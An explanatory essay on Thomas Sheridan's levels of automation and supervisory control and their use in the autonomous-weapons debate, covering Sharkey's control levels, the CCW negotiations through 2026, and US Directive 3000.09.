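# Thomas Sheridan's levels of automation in the debate on autonomous weapons

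## Sheridan's supervisory control and ten levels of automation

Levels of automation are steps on a scale that describes how a person and a computer divide a decision. The best-known scale has ten levels, from level 1, where a human makes the decision without help, to level 10, where a computer makes it and ignores the human. Thomas B. Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and William Verplank published the first version in 1978, in a report on robots for undersea work.

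The scale was written for undersea work but has since entered the debate over autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and much of the discussion concerns how much control people must keep. Research on people and automatic machines already had terms for describing that control. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey adapted levels of control from this research to judge which of them would keep the control of a weapon lawful. Sheridan was asking the more general question of what is left for a person to do once a computer runs the machine.

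### Supervising a machine through a computer

An operator who steers a distant mechanical arm through a delayed signal has to move it, wait to see what happened, and move it again. Writing about space robots in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan traced a way around this to work he published with W. R. Ferrell in 1967. The operator sends the machine a goal instead of a stream of movements, and a computer at the far end handles the details. The sea floor posed similar difficulties. Divers were nearing the limits of safe depth, cameras showed little in murky water, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs alone. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed what was known about operating undersea machines at different degrees of automation for search, recovery and manipulation.

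Sheridan called the middle course supervisory control. A person sets goals for a machine, monitors it and intervenes from time to time, while a computer runs the task between interventions. In the undersea version, the machine acted alone only for short periods and under restricted conditions. The person planned the work, gave the orders, monitored the machine and could interrupt it.

T. L. Brooks, who was writing a thesis in the same MIT laboratory, built a working example around a mechanical arm and called it SUPERMAN. One of its programs took a nut off a bolt. The operator guided the arm to the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and entered commands to grip, turn half a revolution, and pull. If the force reading exceeded a set amount, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back and turned it again without needing the operator to approve each turn. If the nut came away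 freely, the program ended and the operator regained control. The operator could take over partway through by pulling on the control stick, or halt everything with a stop button.

Six years after the undersea report, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) described supervisory control in general terms in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, drawing on a workshop of nine specialists that Sheridan had chaired. They explained the term by analogy with managing people, where a supervisor gives general directives and staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarize the results. In their strict sense of the term, the computer "closes the loop" by reading its own sensors, acting, reading them again and correcting itself, with only blanket authorization from the human. An air-defence battery that tracks and fires under a standing order would fit this sense. In their looser sense, the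 computer only turns raw data into a digestible display or a brief command into detailed actions, without immediate feedback, as a radar console would when merging scattered returns into one labelled track. The supervisor may not be able to tell which kind of system is at work, because everything he or she sees has come through the computer.

The supervisor's job, on this account, is a cycle of five steps:

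1. Plan the task and set subgoals.
2. Instruct the computer.
3. Monitor what it does, with small adjustments.
4. Intervene when necessary.
5. Learn from the result, so as to plan better next time.

The steps of monitoring and adjusting repeat quickly, an intervention leads back to new instructions more slowly, and learning informs planning over long intervals. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

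Most cases are harder because the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything at once, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant facts even with access to them. A great deal therefore depends on the supervisor's trust in the system. Sheridan and Hennessy stressed that operators act on how trustworthy the system seems, regardless of how reliable it is. An operator who trusts it too little wastes time checking its lower-level functions. Operators can also trust it too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cited an experiment in which fairly new operators handed a task to a computer even though the evidence in front of them showed that they did it faster and better themselves.

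Sheridan noted in the space chapter that the subordinate machine need not be remote, so a crew sitting beside its launcher can be supervising in his sense, just as a pilot on another continent can.

### The ten levels

Supervisory control covers a wide range of arrangements, and the scale puts them in order. The version that people now usually reproduce comes from a later article, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In close paraphrase, its levels are these:

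1. The computer gives no help, and the human takes all decisions and actions.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the selection to a few.
4. It suggests one alternative.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a restricted time to veto before it acts automatically.
7. It acts automatically, then necessarily informs the human.
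8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human.

This wording revises the 1978 list. At level 6 of the original, the computer chose an action and told the human in plenty of time to stop it, whereas the 2000 version allows the human only a restricted time. Writers who cite "level 6" without saying which list they mean may therefore be describing rather different safeguards. Level 10 also changed. In the 1978 list, the computer decided whether to do the job at all, and then whether to tell anyone.

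An air-defence crew whose radar picks up an unidentified aircraft heading towards a base could fire, radio the aircraft, send fighters to look at it, or keep tracking it. At level 2 the computer shows all of these options and the crew picks one. At level 4 it recommends a single option, such as firing, but the crew still has to make the choice and carry it out. Level 5 looks much the same on the screen, but the computer fires once the crew approves.

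At level 6 the battery no longer needs the crew's approval to fire. The screen shows that it will fire in, for instance, twenty seconds unless someone stops it, so a crew that is confused, busy with a second track or slow has in effect agreed. At level 7 the crew has no chance to stop the battery, which fires and then reports that it has fired. At level 10 it decides and fires without regard to the crew, and may not report the launch to them.

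The step from level 5 to level 6 is much larger than the step from, say, 8 to 9. Up to level 5, there is no attack if the human does nothing, whereas from level 6 on the human has to act to prevent it, if that is still possible.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who argue about weapons more often use three broader categories. A human is *in the loop* if they must approve each attack, *on the loop* if they watch and can stop it, and *out of the loop* if they cannot intervene in time. Remotely piloted drones belong in the first category. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, noted that drones have relatively little automation and that a person controls any use of their weapons at all times.

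Sheridan's levels correspond roughly to the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". Levels 1 to 5 keep the human in the loop, since an attack requires a human to carry it out or approve it. Level 6, which gives the human a limited time to veto, is the clearest case of a human on the loop. Levels 7 to 10 seem to put the human out of the loop, and they differ mainly in what the computer reports to the human afterwards.

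The levels match the "loop" terms only roughly. If a battery at level 7 reports its launch at once and the crew can destroy the missile in flight, the crew can still stop the attack, and "on the loop" would be a fair description. It would not be if the missile lands in four seconds. Level 7 requires a report but does not specify whether the crew can act on it. Level 6 requires a veto window but does not specify a minimum length, so a window of half a second would satisfy the wording and leave the crew out of the loop in practice.

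A system's level on the scale also depends on which decision is being graded. SUPERMAN's arm determined whether the nut was off without the operator's input, so it ranked high for that small decision. It ranked considerably lower for the whole job, because an operator had chosen the nut, written the program and kept a hand near the stop button. The same problem arises when a commander approves an area and a time and a weapon then selects individual targets within them. Whether that commander is in the loop depends on whether "each attack" means the whole operation or each shot.

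Engineers also use "out of the loop" in another sense, often to describe an operator who is formally in charge but has lost track of what the automation is doing. Such an operator might still hold the approval button at level 5. Smith (2016) complained in a law journal that casual talk of humans "in the loop" or "in control" obscures the system it is supposed to describe. The complaint seems fair. The loop terms help sort weapons quickly, but the claim that a weapon keeps a human in the loop is not very informative without details of the decision, the time available and what the human can see.

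### Four functions, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with part of this difficulty by dividing the task into four functions that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The ten levels mainly describe the last two, although a good deal happens before anyone makes a choice. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate each to a different degree.

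In the air-defence case, acquiring information means scanning the sky with radar and distinguishing aircraft from clutter. Analysis means working out an aircraft's speed and course and estimating whether it is hostile. Selection is the choice to fire, to call or to wait, and implementation is launching the missile and steering it. A battery might automate acquisition and analysis almost completely, leave selection at level 5, and automate implementation as well. Calling such a weapon "level 5" would describe only its selection function.

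A single level can hide how much the computer contributes to a decision. Suppose the analysis software mislabels the aircraft as hostile and the crew has no independent way to check. The crew's approval still counts as level 5, even though the computer has done most of the deciding. A description with four settings at least shows which part of the process to examine.

The three researchers also based a design method on the four functions. The designer picks the functions to automate, proposes a level for each, and asks how that would affect the operator. Workload might rise or fall, and the operator might lose track of what is going on, become complacent, or lose the skill to do the job by hand. The researchers put these effects first because automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can create new demands for coordination. The designer then considers secondary criteria,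 including the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision, and revises the levels accordingly.

### When a wrong decision is costly

Air defence is one of the examples with which the article opens, so its advice on costly decisions has an obvious bearing on weapons. It treats risk as the cost of an error multiplied by the probability of that error:

risk = cost of an error × probability of the error

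Parasuraman and colleagues were comfortable with high automation where the risk, meaning the probability of an error multiplied by its harm, is small. They thought that making people approve every trivial step could overload them. Shooting down an aircraft by mistake does such enormous harm that the risk is considerable even if the error is rare.

Even in such cases, the article argues that high automation may be justified when there is no time for a human to respond. Nuclear power is the standard example. Sheridan and Hennessy had already described reactors in which electronics trigger the main safety systems in an extreme emergency, while human operators take the follow-up actions and handle less threatening failures themselves. A ship's crew is in much the same position when a missile is seconds away, but has time to respond when an unidentified aircraft is ten minutes away. The same battery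 may face both situations in one afternoon.

The other ground for high automation is that no human is expected to rescue the system if it fails, and in that case the article does not rule out even level 10. But if the designer expects a person to take over in an emergency, the designer must show that the operator's awareness, vigilance and skill will survive long stretches when the computer decides. This is hard to show, because a crew that has watched a battery make correct choices for months may be poorly prepared to catch a mistake.

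The rule's burden applies to designs that keep a human in reserve, so a weapon designer could escape it by removing that person. This might be sensible in a factory, where a backup who cannot really help is an expense and perhaps a hazard, but many people would regard the lack of any human backup as the main objection to a weapon. The criteria are for finding the division of work that performs best, and do not cover whether a person should make some decisions even when a machine would make them more reliably.

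### What Sheridan wrote about military uses

This research had military sponsors and military applications. Sheridan and Verplank did their undersea study under a Navy contract, and research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force helped sponsor the committee behind the 1984 report, which named command, control and communication systems as one setting for supervisory control. Sheridan (1989) listed current and future uses of remotely operated robots, starting with space and undersea work and ending with policing and military operations. They appear again in Sheridan (2016), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, alongside agriculture and package delivery.

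Sheridan names the use in these mentions without defending it, so they give neither side of the argument over a ban much reason to claim him. His remarks on responsibility are more relevant to the dispute. *Automation*, a short undated statement by Sheridan, lists the ways in which automation can alienate the people who work with it. Most could apply to an office or a factory, such as lost skills, lost control over one's work and a sense of not being productive. The list also includes misplaced trust and the "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility". Sheridan adds that automation must have limits, which should take account of the user's responsibility, education, expectations and creativity. He was writing about automation in general and did not set the limit at a particular level.

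## The case for a minimum level of human control over each attack

Sheridan did not name a level when he remarked on the limits of automation, but Noel Sharkey has named one for weapons. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want restrictions on military robots. He holds that the law of armed conflict requires a minimum of human control over each attack.

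In the book chapter *Staying in the loop*, Sharkey (2016) proposed grading the supervisory control that a human has over a weapon, instead of arguing over whether the weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. This would make it clearer who commands a weapon and who answers for it. Sharkey granted that an autonomous weapon might comply with international humanitarian law in very narrow circumstances. He replied to those who expect machines to comply more widely one day that nobody yet knows how to build such a machine. He also thought autonomous weapons were by definition less predictable than others, which leaves it unclear how states could carry out the legal reviews that new weapons need.

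### Why a human's approval may not be enough

ICRAC submitted Sharkey's guidelines to the CCW's expert group in April 2018. Their argument is based on the psychology of the operator. Sharkey writes that people reason in two ways. Fast, automatic reasoning starts first and handles routine tasks such as riding a bicycle. Slower, deliberate reasoning handles matters like a diplomatic decision, but it uses up attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it.

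Automatic reasoning has faults that matter a good deal in deciding whom to attack. People reasoning this way settle on one answer and suppress doubt. They also invent intentions, and so can mistake people loading muck rakes onto a truck for people loading rifles. They tend to accept what a computer suggests (automation bias), and they overlook missing evidence. In Sharkey's example of this last fault, an observer sees a man firing a rifle and takes him for a fighter, when a quick look around might have shown that he was shooting at a wolf that was after his goats.

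Judging whether a target is legitimate, and whether an attack would harm too many civilians, requires slow, deliberate reasoning. An operator who approves a strike through quick, automatic reasoning alone has therefore not really made the judgment that the law requires. Sharkey's levels classify weapons by how much deliberation they allow the operator.

| Sharkey's level | Who does what | Closest of Sheridan's levels | Sharkey's verdict |
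|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about the target before starting an attack | 1 | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses among them | 2 and 3 | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | A program picks the target and a human must approve | 5 | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program picks the target and a human has a short time to veto | 6 | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program picks the target and attacks without a human | 7 to 10 | Unacceptable |

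Level 2, in which the operator chooses from a list of targets, is acceptable only if the operator considers whether each target is permissible. A distracted or hurried operator could fail to notice one that is not. Sharkey is particularly wary of ranked lists, because operators may simply choose the top target.

Sharkey argues that level 3 fails because of automation bias, and he cites an experiment with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles. Level 4 adds time pressure, which he blames for the Patriot missile system shooting down friendly aircraft in Iraq. At level 4, an attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, and he argues that this undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians, including the presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. Level 5 describes autonomous weapons, and he rejects it outright.

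The two scales do not match exactly. Sheridan's level 4, where the computer suggests one option and the human carries it out, has no counterpart on Sharkey's. By Sharkey's reasoning, it should fall below the minimum level of control, since the operator still sees only one suggestion and firing the weapon by hand does not test whether that suggestion is right. Sharkey also merges Sheridan's top four levels, but this loses little because a report after an attack usually comes too late to help the people attacked.

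Sharkey also changed the purpose of the scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wrote theirs for designers, while Sharkey uses his as a test of lawfulness. His test is stricter than a requirement to keep a human in the loop, which would allow systems up to Sheridan's level 5. Sharkey accepts systems in which a human chooses from several targets, but not those in which a human only approves a target the computer has picked. An air-defence battery that picks a target but cannot fire until its crew approves would therefore fail his test, even though it is not an autonomous weapon on the ordinary definition.

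The guidelines end with five conditions for meaningful human control. A commander or operator should:

1. know the full context and situation in the target area when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to notice and respond to anything that has changed since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
4. have enough time to think about the target, the need for the attack and the harm it may do;
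5. have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

These conditions seem to matter more to the argument than the levels do. Most of the faults that Sharkey describes can occur without a computer. A soldier with binoculars could misjudge the man with the goats at level 1. Only the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion sets level 3 apart, and an operator with an hour to study one suggested target might resist that tendency better than a commander at level 2 who has to get through thirty targets in a morning. Still, a line between levels is easier to check than a list of mental conditions. An inspector can, at least in principle, find out whether a weapon offers its operator one target or several, but cannot check how hard the operator thought.

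### Matching the level to the weapon and its use

Weapons that shoot down incoming fire are hard to reconcile with any fixed minimum level of human control. The American Phalanx gun, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS defend ships, towns or bases against missiles, rockets and shells, and may have only seconds to do so. On a literal reading of Sharkey's levels, such a weapon is unacceptable if its crew can only veto what it does.

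Two other ICRAC members, Amoroso and Tamburrini, kept his scale but rejected a single required level of control for all weapons. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, they objected that one strict rule could outlaw defences whose lawfulness nobody had disputed, and they thought one loose rule was worse. The Dutch government had argued that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accepted that this might work for a target that planners have already located. But planning gives commanders little control over attacks on targets that turn up later. If a weapon circles for hours searching for a target, civilians may have moved into the area since the commander launched it.

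They worked out the required level from what human control is supposed to achieve. It has to act as a fail-safe when the weapon malfunctions, leave someone whom a court can hold responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. How much control this takes varies with the circumstances, so they proposed "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers the mission, the place and the way the weapon works, and the "then" part gives the lowest lawful level of control.

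Their default is Sharkey's level 1 or 2. A state could allow less human control only under an exception that other states had agreed to and written down. They also reworded level 4 to say that a human supervises the weapon and can override it, without mentioning a restricted time. Level 5 remains incompatible with meaningful human control.

Under these rules, for example, Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow level 4 for a warship's Phalanx gun facing an approaching missile, because the gun's mission is purely defensive, it is protecting a vessel with people aboard, and its target is hardware. At level 4, the gun may fire on its own while a sailor watches and can stop it.

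Now suppose the ship's captain wants to use a similar automatic gun against small boats with crews. The exception for defence against missiles would no longer apply. On the high seas, with no civilians nearby, the rules would require at least level 3, because a human has to check whether anyone on the boats is wounded or surrendering. In a busy harbour, the default would apply again, and a human would have to choose the target. If the gun's software kept learning during use, its behaviour would be harder to predict, which would be another reason to insist on level 1 or 2.

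The Phalanx case has a weakness, which Amoroso and Tamburrini partly concede in a footnote. They suggest that defences against attacks too fast for human reactions may need a special regime, with displays that use colour to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile. But if the sailor cannot react in time, the veto protects nobody. The gun is tolerable in that situation because it is shooting at a missile, far from any civilian.

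They also accept level 3 for attacks on targets that planners have identified in advance, which Sharkey's verdict would forbid. They reason that humans have already deliberated, so the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed.

Fire-and-forget missiles raise the question of what counts as one attack. When an operator fires a salvo at a particular line of enemy tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, each missile is in a sense picking its own target. Amoroso and Tamburrini still put the salvo at level 1, because the human chose those tanks. A missile such as the British Brimstone can also search a "kill box", an area the operator has marked out, and hit whatever suitable target it finds there. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case and would not make an exception for it. An early Brimstone that worked only in autonomous mode did not fit the rules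 of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a human select the target by laser.

This approach suits real weapons better than a single threshold does, but states would have to negotiate every exception, and each state would have an interest in exempting the weapons it already owns. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that states might have to declare which weapons they want to exempt and why.

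### Meaningful human control at the United Nations

Both ICRAC papers tried to define "meaningful human control", a phrase that diplomats already used. Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the British organisation Article 36 with making it central to the debate through papers circulated from 2013, although a writer on robotic warfare had used it about a decade earlier. Article 36 wanted international law to require such control over individual attacks. In its best-known example of inadequate control, a person simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates that they should.

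The phrase caught on with governments partly because it was easy to understand and partly because it was vague. Delegates could discuss how much control people should keep without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins. But China complained in 2018 that terms like this one were too general and needed elaboration.

CCW states agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all the parties, to continue the work. The group agreed in August 2018 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. At the same session, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that states negotiate a binding treaty on meaningful human control, but some major military powers opposed the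 proposal.

Sheridan's ideas reached these talks indirectly. Sharkey's 2018 paper was presented to delegates as an adaptation of research on human supervisory control, but its footnotes cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and work on automation bias later than Sheridan's, not Sheridan himself. Amoroso and Tamburrini took their levels from Sharkey and do not cite Sheridan either.

The experts' draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), adopted neither scale. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which sets no level of control and contains no scale of its own. The phrase pairs "control", the word that Article 36 and Sharkey use, with "judgement", which the United States prefers.

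The rest of the draft is further from Sharkey's position than the phrase might suggest. Under the draft, states must not make or acquire lethal autonomous weapons that they cannot use in compliance with international humanitarian law, and may use lethal autonomous weapons only in accordance with that law. Both rules presuppose that some of these weapons can be lawful. The draft applies to systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. These systems are at Sharkey's level 5, and he would permit none of them.

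*CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, describes a delegation that asked early in 2026 for a ban on any system that does not allow meaningful human control or its context-appropriate equivalent. Delegates were still adjusting the phrase at the last session in September. In a UN transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Delegates adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to another UN transcript, in which their chair briefed the committee preparing the next conference.

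### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, had to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. By midweek, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In its statement of 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross still used Article 36's phrase, urging states to act at once to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force".

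The conference adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 but left open whether that instrument will be legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, while around 100 countries supported them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report. That support had little effect because the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus. Any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes.

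The most detailed account of the bargaining is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Magnus Løvold (2026), who advocates a treaty. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. On the last night, supporters accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" instead of a "protocol". At around 2 a.m., the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of those words, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

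That last deletion matters most for Sharkey's case, because requiring a minimum level of control prohibits all lower levels. The new mandate does not rule out such a prohibition, but Russia or the United States could veto one at any point before 2028.

The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters it was "disappointing" but "could have been much worse". Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the CCW in which no single government would have a veto. Amoroso and Tamburrini had already raised that possibility, noting that the treaty banning anti-personnel mines came about in the same way.

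## The case for human judgment across the whole use of force

The United States helped keep binding rules out of the CCW's new mandate, but has had its own written policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The directive sets no minimum level of human control over each attack. It calls for human judgment, which a commander may exercise long before a weapon fires, and relies on testing and senior officials to catch weapons that might attack the wrong targets.

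### What the directive requires

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. It uses the usual definition of an *autonomous* weapon, one that selects and attacks targets on its own once activated. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon also does this, but its design lets an operator stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

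All these weapons must be designed to let a commander or an operator exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". However, officials who review a proposed weapon must check that its design allows for human judgment in the "planning and employment processes", so a decision made during planning can count.

The directive has a procedure for approving weapons that attack without an operator's approval. It does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Lawfare describes a similar misperception, common even inside the Pentagon, that the directive bans certain kinds of weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

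Suppose the Army wants a drone that patrols a valley and attacks any rocket launcher it recognises. Rocket launchers are a class of target, so the drone is an autonomous weapon. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development begins. They check that the drone will keep to the time and area its commander intends, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't. They also check that the design takes account of the risk to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

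The drone must pass a second review before the Army can field it, this time with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the under secretary for research. Before that review, testers must have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including an enemy's likely countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it acts in unintended ways. Later changes to the software require further testing. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. This resembles the way Parasuraman and colleagues weigh an error's consequences against its probability.

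Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire only at equipment. This second exemption covers a warship's Phalanx gun firing at a missile, a case for which Amoroso and Tamburrini also made an exception. The directive goes further than they did by also exempting supervised weapons that defend uncrewed craft. The last exemption is for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would include some kinds of jamming.

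Exempt weapons must still be tested and allow for human judgment. The directive does not cover mines, although a mine can go off without an operator choosing the victim. In urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the testing rules or the requirement for human judgment.

### Where the categories sit on Sheridan's scale

The directive does not use Sheridan's levels, but its categories roughly follow them.

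| Category in the directive | Closest of Sheridan's levels | Where the fit fails |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | 1 to 5 | After launch, a fire-and-forget missile may leave the operator no way to intervene |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | 6, sometimes 7 | The directive asks whether the operator can prevent unacceptable damage, which neither level specifies |
| Other autonomous weapons | 7 to 10 | The weapon must keep to its commander's limits, whereas a computer at level 10 ignores the human |

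The fire-and-forget missile shows the clearest mismatch between Sheridan's scale and the directive. Its crew selects an enemy tank and launches the missile, which may not detect the tank with its own sensor until it is in flight. The homing stage alone would rank near the top of Sheridan's scale, but the directive classifies the missile as semi-autonomous because a person chose the tank.

That classification also depends on how the crew uses the missile, so it cannot be determined from the hardware alone. The crew must follow procedures that maximize the chance that the sensor will find only the chosen target when it switches on. If the crew fired the same missile into a wood hoping it would find a tank, nobody would have selected a target, and the missile would be working as an autonomous weapon.

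For operator-supervised weapons, the directive is more precise than Sheridan's scale in one respect. Level 6 of the scale sets no minimum time for a veto, whereas under the directive the operator must be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage, so a weapon that gives the operator too little time to veto should fail. But "unacceptable" allows some damage, so a weapon might pass even if its operator could stop it only after the first shot.

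The directive's main dividing line falls between levels 5 and 6. A weapon whose computer finds possible targets, ranks them and recommends one is still semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides which to attack. Sharkey would reject a weapon whose operator only approves the computer's choice, but under the directive that weapon does not need a senior review.

### The Defense Science Board's objection to levels

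The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that also advised the Pentagon, had already argued against using levels at all in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, published in July 2012. It concluded that the many studies of "levels of autonomy" the Pentagon had paid for were not much help to designers. In its view, the studies drew attention to the computer, when the important thing was how the computer and its supervisor worked together. They also implied that a vehicle could operate at one level for an entire mission.

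A drone that flies itself to a search area, shows its crew a possible target and waits for orders has no single level of automation. If it loses its radio link and flies home, the division of work changes again. The board recommended that the department replace levels with a framework that sets out which mental tasks and responsibilities belong to the human and which to the computer. The division could change between phases of a mission and differ between a pilot and a more senior commander. Designers would also have to state what they were giving up for each gain in autonomy.

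This is a good objection to labelling a weapon with one number. It is weaker against Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who in 2000 had divided a task into four functions and allowed each to have its own level. The board did add time and the chain of command, which matter when one person plans an attack and another carries it out days later.

The Pentagon issued its first directive four months after the board's report, and the directive does not use levels either. The timing alone does not show that the report influenced the directive, and the 2023 version does not list the report among its references.

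### Why the United States prefers "judgment" to "control"

American diplomats defended the directive's wording at the CCW, most fully in a 2018 working paper on human-machine interaction. The paper argued that an operator can have plenty of control over a weapon while exercising little judgment. For example, an operator might control every aspect of a weapon but still press the button by reflex whenever it recommends a strike.

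Automation can also carry out a judgment that a person has already made. A commander who decides to destroy a particular column of tanks may get closer to that result with homing missiles than with unguided shells, even though nobody steers the missiles. On this view, the test is whether the weapon does what its commander intended. The paper defended "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible word, since the right amount of human judgment could vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

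The first half of this argument is close to the campaigners' position. Article 36 and Sharkey also object to an operator who simply fires on a computer's prompt. They would give the operator more time and more to do, but the United States is willing to let someone else make the judgment earlier, when there may be hours to study a target and lawyers to consult.

The directive limits time and area because an early judgment can go out of date. These limits would help with a missile that flies for two minutes over open sea, but much less with a drone that spends an afternoon above a town.

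The wording also sets no minimum level of human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the phrase reflects the value of human judgment, but complained that the 2023 revision had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities from 2012. A state could argue that its level of judgment was appropriate for almost any weapon, and other states would have no agreed measure for disputing the claim. This flexibility is useful to a department that applies the phrase to its own weapons through its own reviews, but less useful in a treaty, where states need to be able to recognise a violation.

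### Certifying targets and weapons in advance

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, made a more detailed case for exercising human judgment early. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she argued that last-second human control is often poor, and that the world should ask for "meaningful human certification" instead. Sharkey cites her experiment with a missile interface as evidence of automation bias.

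One of her two cases is from northern Iraq in 1994, where American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but another controller on the same plane, who was talking to the F-15 pilots, did not know this. One investigation found 130 human errors. Humans were in full control throughout, with little time and incomplete information.

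Her other case is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse, but planners had the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and they didn't catch the mistake in review. Cummings argued that for a fixed target like this, the pilot mostly brings the bomb to its release point. A team picks the target days or weeks ahead, and a senior official approves it after consulting lawyers. That approval is probably the most meaningful control, since a pilot watching for enemy missiles is badly placed to reconsider the target.

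She therefore proposed two kinds of certification. Commanders would certify that a target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it remains so. Engineers would have to show that the weapon can identify and attack that target better than a human could in similar circumstances, and can respond to unexpected events within the rules of engagement. In her view, the Tomahawk cruise missile already met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. If a weapon could one day meet it for moving targets too, she thought militaries would be obliged to use it.

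In December 2019, she did not think that any such weapon was near. Computer vision based on machine learning was then "extremely brittle", and she showed how an algorithm could misidentify a school bus or a fire engine in an unusual position. She concluded that humans still had to identify moving targets. Under her proposal, tests of current systems would determine whether this is still true. She also wanted to end American weapon makers' legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents, so that they would bear some of the burden of proof.

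The embassy case does not fit her proposal very well, because the bomb went where planners had sent it, and she would put the certification at the planning stage. She admitted that such mistakes happen but replied that it is at least clear who is accountable for them. That seems right, although it may be little comfort to the victims.

### What testing cannot foresee

More seriously, no test can cover every circumstance of an attack. Cummings herself conceded much of this, writing that engineers did not know how to test such systems for possible errors or predict their behaviour in unforeseen conditions. Better computer vision would reduce errors, but engineers might still be unable to predict where the remaining ones will occur. An enemy also has good reason to look for situations that the testers missed.

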